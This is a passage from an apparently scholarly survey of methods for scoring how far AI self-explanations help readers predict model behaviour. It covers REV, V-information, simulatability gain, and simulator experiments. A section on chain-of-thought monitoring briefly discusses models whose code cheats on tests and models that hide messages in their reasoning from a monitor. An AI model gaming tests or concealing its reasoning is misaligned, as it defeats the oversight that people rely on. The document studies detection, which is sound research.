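Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, applied the conditional measure to explanations in ordinary prose, which they call rationales. In one example, the question is where personal mushrooms can be kept fresh, and the answer is "refrigerator". A rationale might add that cold slows decay, or only repeat that mushrooms stay fresh in a refrigerator. Both kinds did well on earlier scores based on accuracy, because a reader can recover the answer from either.

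To tell them apart, Chen and colleagues construct a vacuous rationale, b, by turning the question and answer into a single statement: "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They then fine-tune two copies of T5 Large, a language model from Google. One copy, g′, learns to give the answer from b alone. The other, g, learns to give it from b together with a rationale r written by a person. The score of a new rationale for an answer y is

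REV = −log g′[b](y) + log g[r, b](y).

A positive score means the rationale supports the answer with information that the vacuous statement lacks, zero means it adds nothing, and a negative score means it points away from the answer.

Rationales written by people had an average REV score of 0.79 on one set of common-sense questions and 0.24 on another, whose rationales were already known to be poor. The average was only 0.08 on a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, where most rationales follow a template such as "A implies B". On 230 of the common-sense questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges, while two accuracy-based scores reversed the last two.

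REV uses V-information to measure how well a text supports a label by human standards, not how well an explanation predicts a model's behaviour, because its two readers learn from correct answers and human rationales. If a model chose "refrigerator" because it was the first option and then wrote a sensible paragraph about cold storage, the paragraph could score highly. Chen and colleagues also scored the reasoning of two large language models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, relative to the answers the models gave. GPT-3's reasoning averaged 0.92 and LaMDA's averaged 0.99, although GPT-3 answered 77 per cent of the questions correctly and LaMDA only 59 per cent.

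Another problem is that the baseline already contains the answer. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *RORA* that this can leave almost no uncertainty for a rationale to remove.

Both problems come from scoring an explanation on the answer it accompanies. The method can be adapted by replacing the task label with the target model's own answer, y′, to a new input, x′. The baseline then consists of the original input, the original answer and the new input:

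score = −log₂ g′[x, y, x′](y′) + log₂ g[x, y, x′, e](y′).

Both readers now learn from the target model's outputs, including its mistakes. An explanation that only restates the first answer scores zero, because both readers already have that answer. The average score over many cases estimates I_V(E → Y′ | X, Y, X′).

Training the readers creates a new problem, however. With enough of the target model's outputs, a powerful g′ could become a near copy of the target, and explanations would again do nothing to improve its predictions. Even with a weaker reader, any sentence that the target model attached to all its answers, such as "I give more weight to age than to cholesterol", would score zero, because the best rule in the family is by definition already fitted to any constant fact it can use, whether or not anyone has stated it.

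A person reading an explanation for the first time has had no such training, and neither has a language model prompted with the explanation. These readers don't satisfy optional ignorance, because they may believe a misleading explanation when they would do better to ignore it. Their average gain can therefore be negative, which V-information never is. Training can also hide a fault in the explanations. If a model's explanations consistently pointed to the wrong answer, trained readers would learn to reverse them and gain a great deal, while ordinary readers would be misled.

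### A limit on the gain in accuracy

Simulation experiments usually report accuracy, so it would be useful to know how large a gain a given number of bits allows. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, derive a limit for a related task. A monitor reads a prompt X and the reasoning Z that a model writes before its output O. It then has to predict some attribute Y of the output, such as whether a piece of code cheats on its tests. The uplift, δ, is the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads the prompt and the reasoning, minus the accuracy of an ideal monitor that reads only the prompt. They prove that

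0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 I(Y; Z | X)),

with the information measured in nats. A nat is the unit that results from using natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

The proof compares the monitor's probabilities before and after it reads the reasoning. The probability of its best guess can't rise by more than the sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits this sum to √(2D), where D is the extra log loss from keeping the old forecast when the new one is right. The average of D over all cases is the mutual information, and averaging before taking the square root never gives a smaller result than averaging after.

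The bound is loose. With 0.12 nats, it allows an uplift of 49 percentage points, which would take the monitor from 50 to 99 per cent accuracy if the attribute is equally likely to be present or absent. In this case, 0.12 nats can raise accuracy to 74 per cent at most. Most of the slack comes from the first step of the proof, which adds the change in the probability of yes to the change in the probability of no. When one rises by 10 points, the other falls by 10, so the same shift is counted twice. Counting only the rise would halve the bound to 24.5 points.

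Anwar and colleagues get a more realistic picture from Fano's inequality, which gives the minimum information needed to reach a target accuracy. For the same evenly balanced attribute, the reasoning must supply at least 0.119 bits for 70 per cent accuracy, 0.531 bits for 90 per cent and 0.919 bits for 99 per cent. Going from 90 to 99 per cent therefore requires almost as much additional information as going from 70 to 90 per cent.

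The bound is also loose when information doesn't improve accuracy. In the earlier example, knowing a patient's age group provided 0.24 bits but left the best guess unchanged, so the real uplift was zero, while the bound allowed up to 57 points.

It matters, too, what the information is about. Anwar and colleagues split the information that the reasoning contains about the output into two parts:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X).

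The first part concerns the attribute that the monitor is looking for, and the second concerns everything else about the output. If the reasoning contains no information about the output, both parts are zero and the monitor can't gain. But reasoning might reveal the names of the variables in a program and give no hint of whether the program cheats. Some information between reasoning and output is therefore necessary for an uplift but not sufficient. (Anwar and colleagues go on to use this quantity as a reward in training.)

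### Where real readers fall short

Real monitors do worse than the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues trace the shortfall to two sources. They treat a practical monitor as first predicting the model's output and then judging whether that output has the attribute. The information gap measures how far the monitor's prediction, after it reads the reasoning, differs from the model's true output probabilities. The elicitation error measures how badly the monitor judges the attribute when it knows the output. Both are averages of extra log loss. If they add up to ε nats, the monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below the ideal.

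For instance, a monitor that can't decipher a model's private code has a large information gap, while one that correctly predicts the program but doesn't recognise the cheating in it has a large elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate with current models, which have little ability to hide messages in their reasoning. If a model did use a private code, they suggest using the same model as the monitor. The monitor would then have the model's own output probabilities, so the information gap would be zero.

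In a simulation test, the attribute to predict is usually the answer itself. Once the reader knows the answer, they have nothing further to judge, so the whole shortfall is an information gap. Using the target model as its own simulator would again close this gap, but it would defeat the purpose of the test, because the model could answer the new question directly, with or without the explanation, and the explanation would get no credit.

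The bound on uplift does not apply to limited readers. In the example with the two test results, the added entry contains no Shannon information beyond the results, so the bound is zero. Yet adding the entry raises a logistic regression's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent. Anwar and colleagues discuss a similar effect in monitoring. A model's output determines whether the attribute is present, so an ideal monitor would need only the output. A real monitor may do better with the reasoning, which can make explicit what would take a lot of work to extract from the code.

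### The cost of learning to predict

V-information depends on how well the best rule in a family predicts, not on how hard that rule is to find. This is why a general statement about the target model received no credit with trained readers, even though a person without that one-line statement might need hundreds of examples to learn the same thing.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes account of what there is to learn. They apply the two-part code of the minimum description length principle to an observer with limited computing time. Of all the programs that can predict data X within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimises

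|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

which is the length of the program plus the average log loss that remains when it predicts the data. The length of P* is the epiplexity of the data, and represents the structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The remaining loss is the time-bounded entropy, which represents everything that looks random to that observer.

Computers generate "random" numbers by applying a fixed procedure to a short random seed. By Shannon's measure, the output contains only as much information as the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that if the generator is secure, its output has nearly the maximum entropy (unpredictable information) and almost no epiplexity (learnable structure) for any observer with realistic computing time.

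Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few simple rules, is a more encouraging case for explanations. An observer with unlimited computing power can apply the rules to every cell and needs no other description. A limited observer does better by learning about the patterns that emerge, such as gliders, which keep their shape as they travel across the grid. "A glider is heading for the corner" is therefore a useful explanation for the limited observer, although it adds no information beyond the rules and the starting position.

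Finzi and colleagues also define a version of their measure that is conditional on a fixed text. If the text already describes some of the structure, the program can be shorter. An explanation that stated a general rule about a model could get credit in this way, which conditional V-information doesn't allow. The paper applies epiplexity to choosing training data. One of its estimates comes from training a neural network and adding up how far the loss at each step exceeds the final loss. A comparable experiment on explanations would test whether readers learn to predict the target model from fewer examples when they have the explanation. A high value would not guarantee that the structure was useful for a particular task, as Finzi and colleagues say of their own measure.

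### Choosing the reader

*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes V-information as an "observer-relative" generalisation of Shannon's measure. The same explanation can provide 1 bit to one reader and none to another, and both figures can be correct. Bits give the scores a common scale, but the scores still depend on the reader, so a score means little unless the researcher also states who the reader was and what that reader already knew.

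The mathematics doesn't determine which reader to use. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately avoid naming a correct family of readers, and advise choosing one for reasons outside the theory. In their work, the choice is a hypothesis about how a network encodes information, while for self-explanations it depends on who the explanations are meant to help.

Philosophical work on explanation between people leads to a similar conclusion. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) models a speaker who tries to be useful to a listener. In the model, better explanations tend to cite what the listener doesn't already know, and which cause is worth citing can depend on the decision the listener faces. Guo and colleagues measure the value of an explanation by how much it improves a decision. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted human decisions, about half of which provided explanations.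 The explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Someone can become better at predicting a model without making better decisions, for example if none of the newly predictable answers would change what they do.

The choice of reader can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose a model explains a heart diagnosis once with a precise technical term and once loosely in everyday words. A cardiologist may predict the model's behaviour better with the first explanation, and a patient with the second. A hospital that wants its doctors to anticipate the model's mistakes should test the explanations on doctors, or on a simulator that makes similar predictions to theirs. An auditor who wants to know whether the explanations contain any usable information has reason to try much stronger readers as well, because a weak reader may miss information that a stronger one could use.

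## How do experimenters measure the gain with a simulator?

Most experiments on self-explanations don't train a reader on the target model's outputs. They use a person or a ready-made language model as the simulator and compare its guesses with and without the explanation. The standard test has four steps:

1. The target model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. The experimenter chooses counterfactual inputs.
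3. The simulator predicts the target model's answer to each counterfactual input, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The target model answers the counterfactual inputs, and the experimenter counts the correct predictions in each condition.

One of Mayne and colleagues' simulator prompts presents the target model as a personnel analyst who has judged that an employee is unlikely to leave her company. The employee is under 30 and has a bachelor's degree, a junior research job and a low salary. The analyst's explanation lists her pay and junior position as risks, but gives more weight to her short commute and lack of overtime. The simulator then reads about a man with a postgraduate degree and an otherwise identical profile, and must predict the analyst's verdict on him. The prompt warns that the analyst's reasoning may differ from the simulator's own beliefs. In the condition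 without the explanation, the simulator still gets both profiles and the analyst's verdict on the woman.

### Human studies

The comparison between the two conditions comes from Hase and Bansal, who had students predict the outputs of small classifiers. In the counterfactual version of their test, each student went through the same items (up to 32) twice, first without explanations and then with them.

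Hase and Bansal also tried to prevent students from scoring well for the wrong reasons. They chose the altered inputs so that the classifier kept its original answer half the time, so always guessing "no change" would be right only 50 per cent of the time. They included as many wrong classifier outputs as right ones, so that students couldn't succeed by working out the correct label themselves. Students had to make a prediction for every item. If they could have skipped items, an explanation that applied to only a few easy cases might have looked better than one that helped a little with all of them.

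Without explanations, the students got about 63 per cent of the counterfactual items right. The most helpful of the five methods showed them a similar example that the classifier had learned to use as a reference point. It raised their accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8.6 points either way. The other four methods had average gains of 2.5 to 7.4 points, all too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Measuring such small effects precisely would have required many more participants.

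People also can't forget an explanation once they have read it, so the round without explanations has to come first, and practice may account for some of the improvement. A language model can make the two predictions in separate sessions.

### Accuracy with the explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* applied the test to large language models but omitted the no-explanation condition. The target models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, answered yes-or-no questions that require several facts and chose the more helpful of two replies to a request. Language models then wrote up to ten follow-up questions for each explanation. For the yes-or-no task, human annotators judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each follow-up question, and the researchers discarded the questions for which it didn't.

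The researchers' prompts include the earlier hummingbird example, in which a reader has to know how much a dollar bill weighs to predict the follow-up answer. The rules allowed this, since annotators were to use their own knowledge for anything the explanation didn't cover.

The main score, precision, is the share of the remaining questions on which the reader's inference was right. A second score, generality, measures how varied these questions are, as one minus the average similarity between pairs of them. The explanation "all birds can fly" applies to more varied questions than "eagles can fly", so it should score higher on generality, but it will have low precision if the model answers that penguins can't fly.

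On the yes-or-no questions, precision was about 80 per cent, against 50 per cent for random guessing. The main finding was that precision had almost no correlation with how plausible people found the explanations (0.01, compared with 0.39 between different people's plausibility ratings). Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more predictive. When the researchers had the models justify answers they had rejected, precision fell from 83 to 38 per cent, so the score is sensitive to bad explanations.

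Besides the missing baseline, another problem is that precision ignores the discarded questions. Only about 59 per cent of the generated yes-or-no questions were kept, and an explanation lost no precision for being irrelevant to the rest. Hase and Bansal's forced predictions would have exposed such gaps.

### Scoring probabilities

Mills, Su and colleagues (2023), in *ALMANACS*, restored the comparison with a control and replaced right-or-wrong guesses with probabilities. ALMANACS is a benchmark, a standard set of test items for comparing methods. Its two target models are small and open, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability y that a model answers yes. The simulator, GPT-4, supplies a forecast ỹ of that probability. The main score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

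D = y log(y/ỹ) + (1 − y) log((1 − y)/(1 − ỹ)),

averaged over the test questions. This is the simulator's expected log loss minus the loss of a forecaster who knows y exactly, so the simulator pays no penalty for randomness in the target model. Suppose the model answers yes 60 per cent of the time. A forecast of 60 per cent has a divergence of zero and a forecast of 90 per cent has one of 0.45 bits, although both lead to the same guess.

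The simulator reads ten similar questions with the target model's answers and explanations, then predicts the model's answer to a new question without seeing an explanation for it. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions include phrases that appear in none of the examples. Mills and colleagues also avoided questions with objectively correct answers, because a short lesson on calculus could help a simulator predict a competent model's answers to calculus problems without containing any information about that model.

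None of the four types of explanation reliably helped the simulator. Adding the models' own written explanations left the average divergence at 0.10 for one target model and raised it from 0.08 to 0.10 for the other, where lower is better. This is weak evidence against self-explanations in general, because the target models had only 3 and 7 billion parameters and the simulator had to generalise from explanations of other questions. The control condition also provided ten of the model's answers, which left less for the explanations to add.

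### Normalized simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues used the four-step test and went back to counting correct predictions. They define the normalized simulatability gain as

NSG = (A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

where A₀ is the simulator's accuracy without the explanation and A₁ its accuracy with it. An NSG of 1 means that the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means that they made no difference to accuracy, and a negative value means that they misled the simulator on balance.

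For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one of 18 target models in the study (all of which had positive gains), average accuracy rose from 72.50 to 82.05 per cent. The simulatability gain is 9.55 percentage points and the largest gain possible was 27.50 points, so

NSG = 9.55 / 27.50 = 34.7 per cent.

The explanations therefore reduced the number of wrong predictions by about a third.

Dividing by the largest possible gain lets experimenters compare tasks of different difficulty. An improvement from 50 to 55 per cent gives an NSG of 10 per cent, while one from 90 to 95 per cent gives 50 per cent, because it removes half of the remaining errors. But the division magnifies noise when the baseline is high. If simulators are already right 95 per cent of the time, an error of one percentage point in the measured gain changes the NSG by 20 points. The scale is also asymmetric, because NSG can't exceed 100 per cent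 but falls to −200 per cent if an explanation lowers accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent.

### From accuracy to bits

The same accuracies can be converted into bits by assuming that the simulator is equally confident about every item and that its confidence matches its accuracy. Without the explanation, it would give each of its guesses a probability of 72.5 per cent, with an average log loss of

−0.725 log₂ 0.725 − 0.275 log₂ 0.275 = 0.849 bits.

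With the explanation, the simulator would give each guess a probability of 82.05 per cent, and the loss would be 0.679 bits. The explanation therefore reduces the loss by about 0.17 bits per prediction. This is only 20 per cent of the original uncertainty, although the number of errors fell by 35 per cent, because the simulator would still give its wrong guesses the same probability as its right ones.

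Such a small saving can hardly ever make up for the length of an explanation. Mayne and colleagues report that explanations from Alibaba's Qwen 3 models average 135 words. If GPT-5.2's explanations were as long, each would have about 810 characters (at six per word, including the space) and take about 810 bits to encode at one bit per character. At 0.17 bits per prediction, each explanation would have to help with nearly 4,800 predictions to save that much. The whole experiment used 7,000 pairs of an original and a counterfactual input, and 7,000 predictions save about 1,190 bits, less than the encoded length of two explanations.

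Experimenters report the gross gain, without subtracting the explanation's length. An explanation of one patient or one employee helps only with similar cases, so subtracting length would make nearly every explanation score worse than no explanation. Longer texts don't automatically score higher on gross gain. The Qwen 3 models' reasoning traces averaged 722 words, but the shorter explanations produced a larger gain.

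The figure of 0.17 bits depends heavily on the assumption about confidence. Suppose the simulator is fully confident in some answers, always correctly, and guesses the rest with 50 per cent confidence. To reach 72.5 per cent accuracy, it would have to be fully confident in 45 per cent of its answers, and its average loss would be 0.55 bits. To reach 82.05 per cent, it would have to be fully confident in 64.1 per cent, and the loss would be 0.36 bits. The table shows how many bits the explanation saves under each combination of the two patterns of confidence. The accuracies, and therefore the NSG, are the same in every row.

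| Confidence without the explanation | Confidence with the explanation | Saving per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Equal on every item | Equal on every item | 0.17 bits |
| Certain or coin toss | Certain or coin toss | 0.19 bits |
| Equal on every item | Certain or coin toss | 0.49 bits |
| Certain or coin toss | Equal on every item | −0.13 bits |

In the third row, the explanation corrects some of the simulator's guesses and also helps it distinguish reliable answers from unreliable ones. Accuracy measures only the first effect, and it doesn't penalise overconfidence. A simulator that is right 82.05 per cent of the time but always assigns its answer a probability of 99 per cent has a loss of 1.20 bits per prediction, compared with 1 bit for one that always assigns 50 per cent.

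Accuracy also doesn't capture the value of an explanation that admits a choice was arbitrary. In one moral dilemma with five deaths on either side, GPT-5.2 wrote that it had chosen the first option "arbitrarily only to fulfill the requirement to choose". If that is true, the right forecast for a similar dilemma may be 50 per cent for each option, but the simulator has to make a definite guess, which is compared with a single answer. Mayne and colleagues suggest sampling several answers from both models, or reading their probabilities directly where possible, and comparing the two distributions. This would bring their measure closer to the one in ALMANACS.

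### What the simulator knows beforehand

The gain also depends on what the simulator sees in the condition without the explanation. Hase and Bansal and Mayne and colleagues both show it the target model's original answer, so an explanation gets no credit for merely repeating it. (An older score, leakage-adjusted simulatability, deals with explanations that give away the answer in a different way.)

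Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the simulator saw only the counterfactual input. Simulators still predicted better with explanations, but the ranking of the six Qwen 3 models changed. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, had the lowest gain by the standard measure and the highest against this baseline. It chose the same answer for almost every case in a dataset, so simulators could predict much of its behaviour from a single example, whatever explanation came with it.

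The chain rule of information theory shows what the two baselines measure. In the notation used earlier, with X and Y for the original input and answer, E for the explanation, and X′ and Y′ for the new input and answer,

I(Y′; X, Y, E | X′) = I(Y′; X, Y | X′) + I(Y′; E | X, Y, X′).

The left side is what an ideal reader gains from the whole original case, including its explanation. The first term on the right is the gain from the case and the bare answer, and the second is the gain from the explanation. A test of self-explanations should measure the second term, so the simulator needs to see the original answer in both conditions. The baseline without that answer is appropriate for measuring how much someone learns from watching the model handle and explain one case.

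### Finding related inputs

Early tests of faithfulness often made counterfactual inputs by inserting a single word into a sentence, for example before a verb or an adjective. This is easy to do with any text, but a random word is often irrelevant to the answer or makes the sentence odd. Hase and Bansal's automatic edits had a similar problem. One edit turned "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" into "Mostly just bothers, but looks a funny moment or two". Hase and Bansal defended such inputs, saying that the classifier has to respond to them somehow and that they wanted to assess all of its possible behaviour.

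More elaborate methods change one meaningful feature at a time, but features often depend on each other. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. We can't reasonably expect an explanation to help a reader predict the model's response to an impossible patient. Changing one feature at a time also can't test whether an explanation describes how features interact, such as high blood pressure mattering only in older patients.

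Asking a language model to write the variants produces more natural questions, and the method in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* tailors them to the explanation. But the results depend partly on which model writes the questions and on its instructions. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* tested this by keeping the explanations fixed and comparing sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of the sets, and others used particular kinds of edit, such as replacing a key term with a synonym, changing "all" to "some", or adding background facts. Adding facts made the target model's answers easier to predict without any explanation. The stronger of two simulators predicted 62.7 per cent of these answers correctly, its highest baseline on any set, so the explanations had less room to improve its accuracy. No type of question produced the largest gain in every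 setting.

Mayne and colleagues searched existing datasets instead of writing new inputs. They sorted numerical features into ranges, so that age in the heart disease data became under 40, 40 to 50, 50 to 60, or over 60. For each record, they looked for others that differed in at most two features, and selected a group in which the correct answers were fairly evenly mixed. For moral dilemmas, which have no fixed list of features, they used pairs of generated scenarios with the same types of people in different numbers.

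Real records have plausible combinations of features, and changing two features at once can test how they interact. But the method requires a table with many similar entries, and it skips records that have too few neighbours. The test is therefore least likely to include unusual patients, for whom a doctor might most want an explanation. Balancing the correct answers also doesn't guarantee that the target model's answers are balanced. If the model gives the same answer on most neighbouring records, a simulator can do well by always predicting that the answer stays the same. Hase and Bansal ruled this out by balancing the classifier's own outputs.

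The limit of two features is a compromise as well. In a separate experiment on the largest Qwen 3 model in the study, NSG fell steadily as the distance grew to five features. NSG therefore measures how well explanations work within a certain distance of the original case, so two scores are comparable only if the distances are similar.

### Free-text answers

All of these tests use questions with a few possible answers. When a model writes a summary or gives advice, we can't expect a simulator to predict the exact words. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, give the example of a model that says a news summary should include the key event. A reader can infer that its summary of an article about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics will mention the ceremony, but can't infer the wording.

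Log loss could in principle be used to score a summary, because a language model used as a simulator can assign a probability to any text. But most of a summary's log loss comes from its wording, so an explanation could score well by revealing which phrases the model tends to use, even if it didn't help predict which points the model would include.

Limpijankit and colleagues instead split each explanation into small pieces of information. They keep a new input only if it contains everything the explanation presents as important, and measure precision as the share of the expected pieces that appear in the new output. Human annotators found a precision of 0.81 to 0.89 for GPT-4 Turbo's news summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for its medical suggestions. A small addition to a medical question can change the advice completely. For example, the model might advise someone with chest pain during exercise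 to train less hard, but if they also mention a new caffeine supplement, it might advise them to stop taking the supplement.

The medical scores are also harder to trust. GPT-4 Turbo split the explanations correctly in 96 per cent of the news cases but only 57 per cent of the medical ones, sometimes confusing a possible cause with a symptom. The news scores may overstate how informative the explanations are, because this test has no condition without the explanation. Most readers would expect a summary to include the key event whether or not the model said so.

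*Do Models Explain Themselves?* suggests another approach, in which the simulator picks out the model's real output from several fakes. This would turn free text back into a multiple-choice question, so experimenters could compare accuracy with and without the explanation and calculate an NSG. The result would depend on the fakes. If a model explains that its summaries include the names of people and places, the explanation will help a simulator reject fakes without names, but it won't help if every fake contains them.

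## What can make the estimate wrong?

Part of a simulator's log loss is uncertainty that no reader with the same material could remove. The rest comes from the simulator's own errors, such as misreading the case or overconfidence in a guess. An explanation can change both parts, and the measured gain combines the two changes.

### True information and excess loss

Let B stand for what the simulator sees in both conditions, namely the original input, the original answer and the new input. Let p be the true probability of the target model's new answer, given what the simulator has read, and q the probability that the simulator assigns to it. The log loss splits into two terms:

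−log₂ q = −log₂ p + log₂(p/q).

Averaged over many cases, the first term is the conditional entropy. The second is the simulator's excess loss, and its average is never negative. If L₀ and D₀ are the total loss and the excess loss without the explanation, and L₁ and D₁ are the same quantities with it, then

L₀ = H(Y′ | B) + D₀ and L₁ = H(Y′ | B, E) + D₁.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

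L₀ − L₁ = I(Y′; E | B) + D₀ − D₁.

The measured gain is the true conditional information, plus the excess loss without the explanation, minus the excess loss with it. Suppose an explanation contains 0.05 bits of information about the new answer and lowers the simulator's excess loss from 0.20 bits to 0.08. The measured gain is 0.05 + 0.20 − 0.08 = 0.17 bits, more than three times the true value. Another explanation might contain 0.30 bits but raise the excess loss from 0.02 bits to 0.15. The measured gain is again 0.17 bits. The measured gain is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information in the explanation.

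McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, make the same point about any estimate that subtracts one model's loss from another's. Each loss is an upper limit on an entropy, but the difference between them can be above or below the true mutual information. In one experiment, they estimated how much information a news article carries about a related article by subtracting the loss of a model given the related article from the loss of a model without it. The estimate was 120.34 bits. When they shuffled the articles so that the pairs were unrelated, the estimate was −2.38 bits, although mutual information can't be negative and is zero for unrelated pairs. The estimate was negative because the model given the irrelevant article predicted slightly worse than the model without it.

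The "true value" depends on the reader. If the target model is deterministic and the ideal reader has its weights, the conditional information is zero and the entire measured gain is a fall in excess loss. Researchers who care about limited readers can replace the conditional information with V-information. The identity keeps its form, but D₀ and D₁ then measure how far the simulator falls short of the best rule in V, provided that V includes the simulator's own rules. Apart from sampling error, the measured gain is the right quantity for someone who only wants to know how much one particular simulator benefits, but it becomes misleading when a study treats it as a property of the explanation.

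Likewise, the measured gain in accuracy is the ideal reader's gain, plus the simulator's shortfall from the ideal reader without the explanation, minus its shortfall with the explanation.

### Weak simulators

A simulator that predicts badly without the explanation has a large D₀, which leaves a lot of room for the explanation to improve its predictions. Mayne and colleagues used five simulators of different strengths, and their results show how much the choice of simulator matters. The table also includes the false-change rate, which is the share of cases where the simulator predicted a different answer among those where the target model kept its original one.

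| Simulator | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with it | Gain (points) | False changes without explanation | False changes with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 76.9% | 11.9 | 38.8% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 35.4% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.2% | 79.5% | 11.3 | 29.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 77.9% | 83.2% | 5.2 | 21.0% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79.4% | 84.2% | 4.8 | 17.2% | 11.8% |

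The three weaker simulators gained 11 to 12 points and the two stronger ones about 5. The weaker simulators also gained more as a share of the largest possible gain, at 33 to 36 per cent compared with about 24 per cent for the stronger ones. Mayne and colleagues' headline figures average over all five simulators, so they would have been lower with stronger simulators.

All five simulators predicted too many changes, perhaps because a simulator given two nearly identical patients treats the difference as important. Explanations roughly halved the false-change rate of the weaker simulators. Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations correct the simulators' errors as well as revealing the target model's reasoning. They therefore consider accuracy with the explanation a better guide to faithfulness than the size of the gain. They attribute the stronger simulators' smaller gains to their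 high baselines, which leave less information to extract, and regard these simulators' results as a tighter bound.

The fall in false changes suggests that D₀ was larger than D₁, but it doesn't show that the explanations achieved this by describing how the target model decides. Any text that made a simulator predict fewer changes would have a similar effect. If the target models kept their answer in 70 per cent of cases (an assumed figure), the fall in Qwen3-32B's false-change rate from 38.8 to 20.4 per cent would add 12.9 points to its accuracy. Its accuracy rose by only 11.9 points overall, so it would have become slightly worse at predicting the changes that did occur. Telling the simulator that "this model usually keeps its answer" might have helped nearly as much.

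Accuracy with the explanation, like precision, has no baseline. Gemini 3 Flash was right 79.4 per cent of the time without any explanation, about as often as Gemma 3 27B was with one. This comparison is rough, since the two stronger simulators made only about a sixth as many predictions as the others. Stronger simulators also don't provide a strict bound, because their excess losses can also differ with and without the explanation.

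The choice of simulator had less effect on the ranking of the 18 target models. Mayne and colleagues found a Kendall's W of 0.75 between the five simulators' rankings, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. W rose to 0.95 when they compared rankings based on averages over four simulators at a time. Gemma 3 27B seemed to favour explanations from Gemma models, but OpenAI's simulators showed no preference for explanations from OpenAI models, and Gemini 3 Flash gave Gemini models relatively low scores. A ranking based on several simulators is therefore more reliable than the size of any one gain.

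In other experiments, whether explanations helped or harmed prediction depended on the simulator's strength. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations from two Qwen models with five simulators, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help any of the five. After training, their explanations improved the weak simulators' predictions but worsened those of the strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A weak simulator may still benefit from such claims if its own guesses are worse. The paper suggests that its results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different.

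### Simulators that ignore explanations

If a simulator ignores the explanation, L₁ equals L₀ and the measured gain is zero, however informative the explanation is. The simulator's excess loss grows by the information it did not use, so D₁ = D₀ + I(Y′; E | B).

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* investigates whether this happens in practice. The target models are small text classifiers that, for example, judge whether a film review is positive or whether a biography describes a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. In each trial, the simulator predicts the classifier's outputs for 20 texts. Depending on the condition, its prompt may also include 20 other texts with the classifier's outputs, and explanations of those outputs. The explanations come from outside methods, such as LIME or a separate language model, so they aren't self-explanations. The simulator never sees explanations of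 the texts it is tested on.

The researchers chose the texts so that the classifier was right about half of them and wrong about the other half. A simulator that always gave the correct label would therefore score 0.5. Simulators that saw a description of the task and the names of the classes, but no examples or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a simulator that matches the classifier on every text it got right must also match at least 40 per cent of its errors to score 0.7 (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Presumably the simulator and the classifier misjudge many of the same ambiguous texts, and some of the supposedly correct labels may be wrong.

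With explanations, three of the four simulators scored slightly higher and the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, scored slightly lower. The three that improved agreed with each other on about 85 per cent of their predictions. For IMDB film reviews, the simulators almost always chose the correct label, whatever else was in the prompt.

This could be because the explanations contained little that the simulators didn't already know, or because the simulators solved the classification task themselves and neglected the explanations. The paper favours the second possibility, which it calls the shortcut hypothesis. Part of the evidence comes from two methods that describe the concepts a classifier uses. For the class "dentist", one method listed "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" as evidence for the class, while the other listed "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" as evidence against it. Simulators averaged 0.712 with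 either description. Explanations also helped most with a dataset of emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where simulators couldn't rely as much on their own judgement. But the paper acknowledges that none of this proves the simulators ignored the explanations.

One possible remedy is to tell the simulator not to solve the task itself. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which measures normalized simulatability gain, does this by prompting the simulator to predict the AI's behaviour and "not to answer the question yourself". In the classifier experiments, however, a similar instruction generally lowered the scores. The simulators were told to reproduce the classifier's output "even when you would otherwise disagree", and they may have started to disagree in the wrong places.

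The gains in Mayne and colleagues' experiments were large enough to show that simulators do sometimes use explanations. Their simulators were given an explanation of a nearly identical case, which is much easier to apply than explanations of 20 unrelated texts. The simulators in the classifier experiments also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, and the tasks were probably familiar from their training. If such a simulator shows no gain, that is weak evidence about the explanations unless the researchers have shown that it can use a good one.

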